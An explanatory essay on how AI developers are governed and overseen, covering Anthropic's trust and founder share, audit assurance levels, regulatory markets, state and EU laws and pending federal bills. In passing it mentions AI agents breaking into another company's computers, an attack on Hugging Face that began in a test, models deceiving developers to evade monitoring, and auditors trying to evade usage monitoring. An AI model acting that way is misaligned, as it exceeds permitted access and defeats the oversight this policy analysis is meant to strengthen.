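Anthropic described its more unusual board-level governance in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic intends the trust to have five independent trustees.

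The seven co-founders control another special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that a majority of the founders decides how to vote it, so any four can control its vote. Financial Express puts each Amodei's holding after the offering at 3.2% of Class A stock, the kind the public can buy, and the other founders' stakes are similar. Four founders who together hold about 13% of that stock could therefore outvote all other shareholders combined on these matters.

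The trust has strong power to appoint and remove directors, because neither investors nor founders can outvote it on the majority it selects. Its power to stop work is weaker. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, so it would have to replace directors and rely on the new ones to act. It can veto a risk report that depends on marginal risk, but not an ordinary one. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz notes that the trust did not request a review of the August report.

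The reporting line is also a problem. The trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from a Nasdaq rule that requires an independent committee on nominations and governance. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. She also chairs the board and is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. An employee who took a concern past him would reach a board led by his sister. The founders' share has a similar weakness, because it can protect the company from investors who want faster releases but not from the founders' own mistakes.

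OpenAI's structure gives a nonprofit more formal power. Since OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove all the directors of the commercial company, OpenAI Group. The foundation's safety and security committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the group's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

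However, when the restructuring took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the group's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The main exception was the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who sat only on the foundation's board. The foundation also received a stake of about 26% in the group, so halting a profitable release could reduce the money it has for charity. And the power to halt releases may not stop staff from using a model that OpenAI has no plans to release.

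### When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive

In November 2023 OpenAI's board showed how ineffective formal powers can be. The nonprofit's directors controlled the whole company, and no investor could outvote them. On 17 November four of the six dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them, but they gave the public few details.

More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares at a high valuation. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the letter too. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

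The board could legally dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last, because the company could not function without its staff. Stix and colleagues cite the episode as a warning that an oversight board's effectiveness depends on its final authority and on whether others can disband or overrule it. Anthropic's trust could face the same difficulty if it moved against a popular founder, and it would have to work through the directors first.

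A board is more likely to prevail if employees already know why it is worried. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, which might help them judge a dispute between directors and management, though they would still have a financial interest in the company's success. A board could also start with a smaller step than removing the chief executive, such as delaying a model until someone repeats a test, which staff would find easier to accept.

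### How staff can report problems

An engineer may notice a broken rule long before a committee does. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or at least one executive who does not report to that officer. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect whoever made the report from retaliation and give the board quarterly updates, including on complaints it could not substantiate. If it confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly. Since early 2026, staff have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

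Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. The policy does not require this for complaints about the chief executive. Anthropic also says it will not use non-disparagement agreements, which bar people from criticising a company, to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

Stix and colleagues propose that an independent third party run an anonymous reporting system, which could pass complaints to the overseeing board and, where necessary, to government agencies. This would help employees who do not trust management to investigate itself. They also want penalties for managers who retaliate, though a company's promise to punish its own managers is weaker than legal protection for whistleblowers. They warn against relying only on staff reports. Employees can report only what they notice, and tightly restricting access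 to a model leaves fewer people who might notice a problem.

### Can employees check their own bosses?

The main objection to internal controls is that internal reviewers depend on the people they check. Managers control reviewers' pay and promotion, and often the information they need. Schuett acknowledges that senior management can capture internal auditors. Even when nobody pressures them, employees who own shares may also lose money if they delay a profitable product.

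Supporters can reply that banks and other listed companies have the same problem and still use internal auditors. Reporting to the board gives auditors some protection. Gomez and colleagues also suggest combining an internal head of audit with outside specialists, who depend less on one employer and can bring expertise that the company lacks. But banks also have government examiners, who can ask whether the auditors did their job. Banking is therefore a better argument for internal audit as part of a larger system than for internal audit alone.

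Companies sometimes restrain themselves at a cost. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* describes a six-week delay that will run until January, or longer if Amodei is not satisfied with progress. The company has also moved dozens of employees to safety work. This is good evidence that a chief executive can slow a company down, even soon after it has sold shares to the public, but much weaker evidence that anyone else at Anthropic could have forced the pause on an unwilling chief executive.

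Management can also change the rules. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's framework depends on trusting the company, because the company can rewrite it at any time, as it did in February 2026 when it dropped some unilateral commitments. The board has to approve changes and consult the trust, which makes a hasty rewrite harder, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's separate framework for complying with the law contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

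Anthropic accepts part of the objection. Its recommendations for the whole industry include controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from bypassing the rules on using the company's most capable models. Anthropic does not commit to meeting those recommendations on its own, because it fears falling behind less careful competitors. It also thinks the best way to implement them is probably to have third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

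## The case for independent assessors with private access

Anthropic would like third parties to judge developers' safety arguments, but they would need to see evidence that the public usually cannot. Supporters of independent assessment propose that companies open their systems and records to outside experts, who would keep what they see confidential and publish their conclusions. Investors already rely on this kind of arrangement when an accounting firm reads a company's private books and signs an opinion on its accounts.

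The most detailed plan for AI is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors published in January 2026. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have experience of doing audits and would also benefit from wider demand for them.

### Why publication is not enough

Some safety evidence is dangerous to publish. An analysis of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon could help a reader build one, and a detailed account of a company's filters would show people how to get around them. Other evidence contains trade secrets or customers' data. Brundage and colleagues expect a growing share of the evidence to be private, partly because developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use.

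Even if a company published everything, most readers could not judge it. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed a hacking test. To interpret this result, a reader has to know how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities. An expert with the logs can answer these questions and rerun the test, but it would be wasteful for every hospital choosing an AI supplier to hire one.

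An auditor who works with several developers can notice that one has fixed a fault that another has not yet found. This is useful for safety, but it makes companies nervous about what else the auditor might pass on.

Private access still requires trust. Readers who doubt the company must instead trust the auditor, whom the company usually chooses and pays.

### Auditing the whole company

Under the proposal, an auditor would verify the company's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against outside standards. Verification alone would achieve little if a company claimed only that it had thought about safety before a release. Auditors under the White House Accord need only check that a company's controls operate as intended.

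Auditors have few outside standards to use. Most existing rules require a developer to have a safety policy but don't specify what the policy must achieve, and there are no generally accepted, detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Until such criteria exist, auditors will have to rely heavily on each company's policy and on their own view of good practice.

Audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence. Auditors would mainly assess the company as a whole, because an accurate finding about one model can give a false impression of the others. A developer runs many models at once, and an auditor who approves the public chatbot may never see an internal version with wider permissions. An audit of Anthropic's public products alone could have missed the gap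 in its filters for contractors' chats.

Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still cause harm when engineers give it tools and let it work through a long task. Strong protections on a public product are of little use if a thief can copy the model's weights from a badly secured server and run the model without those protections.

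Auditors would examine the company's models and software, its computing hardware and its governance, including who can approve a release and what pressures they face. Hardware records matter because training a large model takes many chips. If the company cannot explain how it used its chips, it may have a model it has not disclosed.

### Findings that expire

Engineers can change how an AI system behaves without touching the model, for instance by loosening a filter or connecting the system to a new source of information. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that each finding list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and lapse when one of them changes materially. Suppose an auditor confirms that a company monitors everything a model does. If engineers later connect the model to a new internal tool, the finding would lapse until someone checked that the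 monitoring covered the tool.

Auditors would review matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A major training run, a release or an incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor the settings that change fastest.

This would help with the daily retraining that Kwon and Casper described. But there is no agreement on how large a change has to be to count. If even small changes count, a company that updates its systems every day might never hold a valid finding, while a looser threshold would let it class every change as immaterial.

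### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an audit's readers still have to take on trust. To see how they differ, suppose a developer claims to monitor a model whenever staff use it.

At **AAL-1 (limited assurance)**, the auditor studies one system for a few weeks or months. The company lets the auditor query several versions of the model, switch some filters on and off, read selected documents and interview key staff. For the monitoring claim, the auditor could read the policy, ask the responsible team how the monitoring works and look for contradictions. The auditor would still have to take the company's word that its practice matches its documents, and could conclude only that nothing in the evidence contradicted the claim. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the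 first audits at this level.

At AAL-2 (moderate assurance), the auditor spends at least several months on the work and relies mainly on direct evidence. The company provides grey-box access, samples of logs, and records of decisions and past incidents, and lets the auditor interview staff from several departments. The auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model it is examining is the one in use.

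An auditor at this level could pick past sessions at random from the usage log and check that the company monitored each one. If 1% of sessions had escaped monitoring, a sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of missing all of them. The auditor could also try to evade the monitoring, as METR's tester did at Anthropic, in case the software records a session but misreads it. If both checks went well, the auditor could conclude that monitoring works for the sessions in the log. But if some staff reach the model by a route that the log does not record, no sample from the log will reveal it. The auditor has to assume that the sampled areas are typical and that the company is not hiding anything.

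At AAL-3, the high-assurance level, several auditors work with the company for years. They have white-box access to every model and can examine any system or decision. They also track how the company uses its chips, which helps them detect unmonitored sessions. If the chips ran the model for 10,000 hours in a week and the monitored sessions account for 9,600, the company has to explain the other 400. If it can do so every week, the auditors can conclude that no substantial unmonitored use took place. They still have to trust that nobody has tampered with the measuring tools.

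At AAL-4, the level of very high assurance, the auditors assume that the company may be trying to deceive them. They use logs that reveal tampering, hardware that gives cryptographic proof of what it is running, surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. Separate teams share no data or tools, so they are less likely to share a blind spot. The auditors could conclude that staff had not used the model unmonitored, even if the company had wanted to hide such use. The company might still evade them with a method that no expert has thought of. Governments might want this level of confidence to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

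| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2 | At least several months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

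The costs are very uncertain, and the dates for the top two levels were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic, well short of the months that AAL-2 requires.

The upper levels are hard to reach because the auditor has to show that nothing is missing. For example, an employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, would let a company prove a fact about its system without revealing the system, but they need too much computation to be practical at scale. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried secure hardware that hides the model from the tester and the test from the company, though only on small models not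 in commercial use.

At the lower levels, companies will probably object less to the price than to the delay, the demands on their engineers and the risk of a bad result. A $1 million audit would have cost Anthropic about 0.02% of its 2025 revenue. The Accord does not specify how deep its audits should go, so a short review could satisfy it.

### Regulatory markets

Audits leave open who sets the standard and who makes a reluctant company comply with it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark address both questions in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They propose that the government decide what outcomes it wants, license private regulators to achieve them, and require companies to buy the services of one. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.

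The scheme is meant to fix two weaknesses. Governments struggle to turn goals into technical tests quickly enough. Industry standards bodies have the technical skill, but voters never gave them authority to decide how much risk or discrimination the public should accept. The public often cannot read their standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 AI standards from the International Organization for Standardization, under a licence that forbade them to share the documents.

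A private regulator would have more power than an auditor. It could write rules for its customers, monitor them and, with the government's authorisation, fine them. It might also build new tools, such as software that continually samples what an AI system does. Hadfield and Clark hope competition for customers would attract investors and engineers to this work, which they think governments are poorly suited to do.

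#### Gaining and losing a licence

Hadfield and Clark illustrate licensing with red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The government would announce a deadline for every frontier developer to have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. It would then appoint a group of experts and give them a goal, such as high confidence that no model makes it easier for terrorists to produce certain toxins.

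Companies that wanted a licence would show the experts their methods. The experts would decide whether the methods were good enough to meet the goal, and raise the requirements as they learned more. Companies that got a licence could then sell their services as regulators to developers, who could compare prices and switch between them.

A private regulator would have to keep achieving the goal to keep its licence. Officials could check whether it was doing so by attacking models it had approved. If they obtained dangerous help from one, they could attach conditions to the regulator's licence, suspend it or revoke it. If the licence were revoked, the regulator would lose its business and its customers would have to move to a competitor.

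#### The most lenient regulator

A developer that can choose its regulator has a reason to choose the one that demands least. Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency rather than quality, because every licence would require the same outcome.

This works if the government can measure the outcome. For example, it can count self-driving car accidents and see which regulator's customers have too many. Catastrophes are much harder to judge this way because they are rare. Suppose that a lenient regulator's customers have a 1% chance of causing one each year, and a strict regulator's customers have a 0.1% chance. After five years, the lenient regulator has a 95% chance of a clean record and the strict one has a 99.5% chance, so their records will probably look identical. Officials would have to rely on tests such as the simulated attacks, which require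 skilled staff, and the shortage of such staff was one reason for the scheme. They would need fewer skilled staff, however, if they checked only a sample of each regulator's work.

Revoking a regulator's licence is also a weak threat if developers have no other regulator to switch to. The five major US developers may not provide enough work for several competing regulators. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting each regulator's share of the market. They also suggest letting regulators work internationally under licences from several governments, which would bring in more customers.

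#### What the states have done

Several US states have adopted parts of this model. Fathom (2026), a group that promotes the idea, reports that Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot in May 2026 in which the state sets safety goals and private "independent verification organizations" decide how to test for them. It also reports that Virginia ordered a study of such bodies a month earlier.

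Illinois went further in one respect by requiring annual independent audits, from 2028, of whether the largest developers followed their own safety plans. However, The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) points out that the state has no licence or registry for auditors. Large accounting firms know how to check compliance but would have to add expertise in frontier AI. Specialist testing groups have that expertise, but they usually test models rather than check compliance, and many have research ties to the companies they would audit.

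Two California laws signed in September created a compulsory register for people who audit compliance with the state's AI laws and a voluntary state credential for verification organisations. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law requires developers to have an audit. Illinois, by contrast, requires audits but does not license the auditors.

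California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. In November an expert panel that included Hadfield recommended compulsory independent testing and licences that the state could revoke. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel also suggested considering whether state officials should assign auditors to companies. Assigning auditors would stop developers from choosing the most lenient one, but it would weaken the competition that Hadfield and Clark's original scheme depends on.

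### Which tests should governments run themselves?

Some tests may be too sensitive for private assessors. A tester has to know the right answers to judge whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, and governments keep those answers secret. In biology, the test questions and answer key may also be dangerous to spread. A public body can use classified knowledge and does not depend on the developer's fees. Hadfield and Clark note that Britain founded its institute on the view that governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations". Tests by the British and American institutes have found problems that developers fixed before release.

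Brundage and colleagues nevertheless want private organisations to do most of the auditing. Governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and a government that both tests and enforces could use an investigation to punish a company it dislikes. It can also suppress results, as the US administration did with CAISI's assessments.

The proposal would leave governments to set minimum standards, approve auditors and punish negligent ones. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a US nonprofit that Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The board inspects the work of financial auditors and can discipline them. Under the proposal, audits at AAL-4 would probably need government involvement, partly for reasons of secrecy.

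These views can be combined. A public institute could test whether models can help people with weapons, while private auditors examined the rest of the company. If the auditors weren't allowed to see the institute's results, they would have to tell readers that this part of their conclusion relied on the government's assurance.

### Insurers and government buyers

Insurers might require audits even where no law does. They lose money when they misjudge a risk, so they have a reason to pay for good information. They could charge less to businesses that use audited models, and those businesses would then press developers to have audits. Insurance against cyberattacks developed in a similar way. It struggled until standard security assessments gave insurers the data they needed. The AI Underwriting Company, whose staff include two of Brundage's co-authors, has proposed a standard that would let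 insurers take audits into account.

So far, though, many insurers have responded to AI by refusing to cover it. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate liability policies, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. The National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* reports that new standard wording, which took effect in January 2026, lets insurers exclude injury and damage caused by generative AI. Cyber insurers, by contrast, have added AI to their policies, but often with low limits. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a $5 million policy that might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim.

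Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. Suppose 100 businesses use the same model, and each has a 1% chance a year of a $10 million claim. If their failures are unrelated, the insurer can expect about one claim a year, costing $10 million. If every failure comes from a single fault in the model, the average cost is the same, but the insurer pays $1 billion in about one year out of a hundred and nothing in the others. An audit that halves the chance of the fault also halves the average cost, but the insurer must still be able to pay the $1 billion. Better audits may therefore bring down premiums without persuading insurers to cover the largest risks.

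*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage, to make insurers' position clearer. It also recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence. A contract could specify the assurance level, the risks to cover and the auditor's qualifications. Officials who reward companies for safety measures could use audits to check which companies have adopted them.

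Lawsuits give companies another incentive to be audited. Connecticut's pilot would let a company use its verification as evidence in a lawsuit against it, and California's law may also help an audited company limit its liability. But if the audit is poor, a company could gain legal protection without making anyone safer. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving developers broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits.

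All these incentives are weaker for a developer that does not need the customer, the contract or the insurance. Safe Superintelligence, which has put research ahead of selling products, has few buyers who could ask it for an audit. The same is true of any model a developer keeps for its own use.

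## The case for public authority over AI companies

A developer with few customers and no need for insurance can refuse every auditor unless a law requires it to admit one. Supporters of public authority want governments to impose binding duties on AI companies, but they disagree about how much officials need to see. Some think the law can work with little access if it makes companies publish safety rules, follow them and report serious incidents. Others think the lack of access is the main problem, and want government inspectors inside the companies, official approval before a model's release, or a power to halt development.

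### Enforced self-regulation

The idea behind the lighter approach is older than the AI industry. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, describes enforced self-regulation, in which a company writes its own rules and the state can punish it for breaking them. In their version, a public agency first approves the rules or sends them back for improvement. The company's compliance staff do most of the inspecting, and if managers overrule them, the head of compliance must tell the agency. Government inspectors mainly check that the compliance staff are doing their job, which requires much less access than inspecting everything themselves.

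Ayres and Braithwaite expected these rules to fit each company better than a single industry-wide rule, and to keep up better with new technology. They also wanted regulators to start with persuasion, then escalate to warnings, fines and finally revoking a company's licence. A company that knows it could lose its licence has a reason to cooperate early.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, follows a similar logic. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem the law is meant to solve: lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, and disclose evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules later. Unlike Ayres and Braithwaite's design, SB 53 does not require officials to approve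 a company's rules or developers to hold a licence that can be revoked.

### What the current laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but its duties start on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has a similar law. In Europe, the AI Act sets the duties, and the code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a standard way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act.

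| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Yes, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Write it, follow it and send it to the AI Office |
| Internal use | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | Covered by the framework, but detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market |
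| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for some employees | No protection in the act | Protection under EU whistleblower law |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |

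In California, developers must also publish a report before they release a new or substantially modified model. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the report must include the model's capabilities, its intended uses and the results of risk assessments. The public sees less of what happens afterwards, because the California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from the state's public records law. The European code relies even more on confidential documents. Companies send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, and publish summaries only where doing so would help assess or reduce a risk.

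California's most extensive requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Safe Superintelligence, which has few sales, would probably be exempt no matter how capable its models became.

The laws also differ on what counts as an incident. Under the European code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. SB 53 has a narrower definition. Lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that hurt someone, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A developer has to report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, but not necessarily if the model only breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July. SB 53 does cover a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, even if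 nobody is hurt, but only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

Whistleblowers could fill some of these gaps. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that a Californian developer may not stop a covered employee from disclosing information if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company is endangering the public or breaking SB 53. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. A contractor, or an engineer on another team who noticed a problem, would have to rely on general employment law. The expert panel advising Governor Newsom has recommended extending the protection to contractors and former employees, and cutting the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours.

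### What a $1 million fine can do

In the earlier example, a developer gained $100 million by skipping a round of tests, and the regulator caught such breaches one time in ten. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, so the expected loss is 0.1 × $1 million = $100,000, one-thousandth of the gain. Even if the regulator caught every breach, the company would still keep $99 million after paying the fine. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, so a $1 million fine would have cost it about two hours' revenue.

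A prosecutor might count several violations in one episode, but it would take more than 1,000 to outweigh the gain at those odds. An earlier version of SB 53 capped fines at $10 million, which would also have been far too low. The European ceiling of 3% of revenue would be $138 million for a company with Anthropic's 2025 revenue, enough to deter the same breach if the regulator caught at least 73% of offenders. One proposed ballot initiative in California would go further, with fines of up to 20% of a company's revenue from the state, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office.

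SB 53's fines can still enforce cheap duties. If publishing a framework or filing a quarterly summary costs $20,000 in staff time, an expected loss of $100,000 is enough to make a company do it. For anything expensive, such as delaying a release, the law depends on how people respond to what the company discloses. Journalists can compare the company's conduct with its framework, customers can leave, and people the company has harmed can use the framework against it in court.

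A company may respond to the risk of fines by promising less. If the law punishes it for breaking its own rules, vague rules are safest, and staff can spend their time on documents that satisfy the law without changing how anyone builds a model. Calvin complains, for example, that Anthropic's legal framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

Supporters can answer this charge of box-ticking by restoring the step California left out, in which a public agency checks whether the rules are good enough. The panel advising Newsom favours a version in which the state would set minimum standards and evaluators it licenses would apply them. Wiblin points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would have to prove their compliance, and that a court could halt further development if they failed to. This would require much more access than SB 53 does, so it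 would lose some of the lighter approach's appeal.

### When a broken promise is illegal

A voluntary promise can also create legal duties. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC can treat a company's statements as deceptive if they are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

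Suppose a developer advertises that an outside expert tests every model before release, and then releases one untested. The FTC can demand the company's records, even if the company never agreed to share them. It can then sue, or negotiate an order that requires the company to keep its promise and submit to regular checks. Breaking such an order can be expensive. In 2012 Facebook accepted an FTC order over claims that it had misled users about their privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the order.

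However, the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision greatly reduced its power to make companies return money to consumers. Deception is easier to prove when the promise is specific and customers care about it, but a promise to monitor a model used only inside the company may not affect what anyone buys. A company can also avoid breaking a promise by withdrawing it first or never making one. The Cato Institute adds that it is unsettled whether the government could impose other sanctions on a signer of the White House Accord while an FTC case is under way.

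The FTC is investigating two of the largest AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, over possible violations of consumer protection law. The inquiry began in the summer, and in October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies. CBS News reported that it had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The subpoenas show that an agency can obtain internal evidence without a special AI law, although they do not mean that the FTC has found a violation. However, the agency obtains this evidence after the fact, when a dangerous model may already have been in use for months.

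### The case for inspectors and a power to stop

Supporters of stronger authority think the lighter approach relies on companies to report what they have most reason to hide. Senator Elizabeth Warren has argued that technology executives cannot reliably police themselves, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told AP that as models improve, people find it harder to understand why the models act as they do, which makes oversight harder. If so, a company's own account of a model will become less reliable even when the company is honest.

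Regulators in other dangerous industries require companies to hand over evidence. Kwon and Casper note that drug companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration their trial plans and results before and during testing. Officials can therefore review a drug when its risks are least understood, long before it goes on sale. A similar rule for AI would give officials evidence about a model while its developer could still change or abandon it.

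Representative Josh Gottheimer also argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace official reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A bill he introduced in November would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release, along with information on their training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to review each model, extendable by another 30.

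The US government has already taken models offline without any such law. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and that a legal technology firm sued. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. This is evidence against the view that rejecting new laws keeps the government out of AI. Officials can already stop some models, with few rules on when they may do so or what evidence they need, and a statute could limit that power as well as extend it.

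### One model under three bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would create a new AI regulator inside the Commerce Department. Suppose a leading developer has trained a model that it wants to sell after using it to help design a successor.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the regulator the least control over the model. The developer would have to publish a framework explaining how it decides whether to use a model internally and whether to release it, and a third party would audit its compliance every year. Licensed private organisations would also assess the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These assessors would judge whether the safeguards were adequate, not only whether the company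 had followed them. But the developer would not need anyone's permission to start using or selling the model.

The bill counts safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which could allow very dangerous models. If an assessor simply multiplied each outcome by its probability, a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would have an expected cost of $10 billion, and would pass if its expected benefits were $11 billion. Those benefits might also go to people other than the ones at risk.

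WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development if the danger became imminent, with civil or criminal penalties for defiance. But without inspectors at the company, the Secretary might not learn of the danger in time.

The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a model is released. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent verification organisations to examine models, so the government could block a release but would get much of its evidence from private assessors. If approval were required only for public release, a developer could use the model for months to design its successor before anyone outside the company had to approve it.

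The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block them. CAISI could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew, or to keep a set level of human oversight over their research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest of the three. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, but the Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately.

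A fourth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the maximum rate, a company that defied an order to protect a $100 million gain would owe that much after five days. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, because that attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

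None of these bills is law. Schiff introduced MONITOR in the Senate on 3 December 2026, and SAFE AI is still a discussion draft. FRONTIER's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not signed on to the revision by Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the revision would add audits and disclosures on the use of AI to build new AI. It would also override only state laws weaker than the federal one, whereas the July text would have barred states from adding their own duties in several areas. That change matters to safety advocates. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because it would have overridden so much state law.

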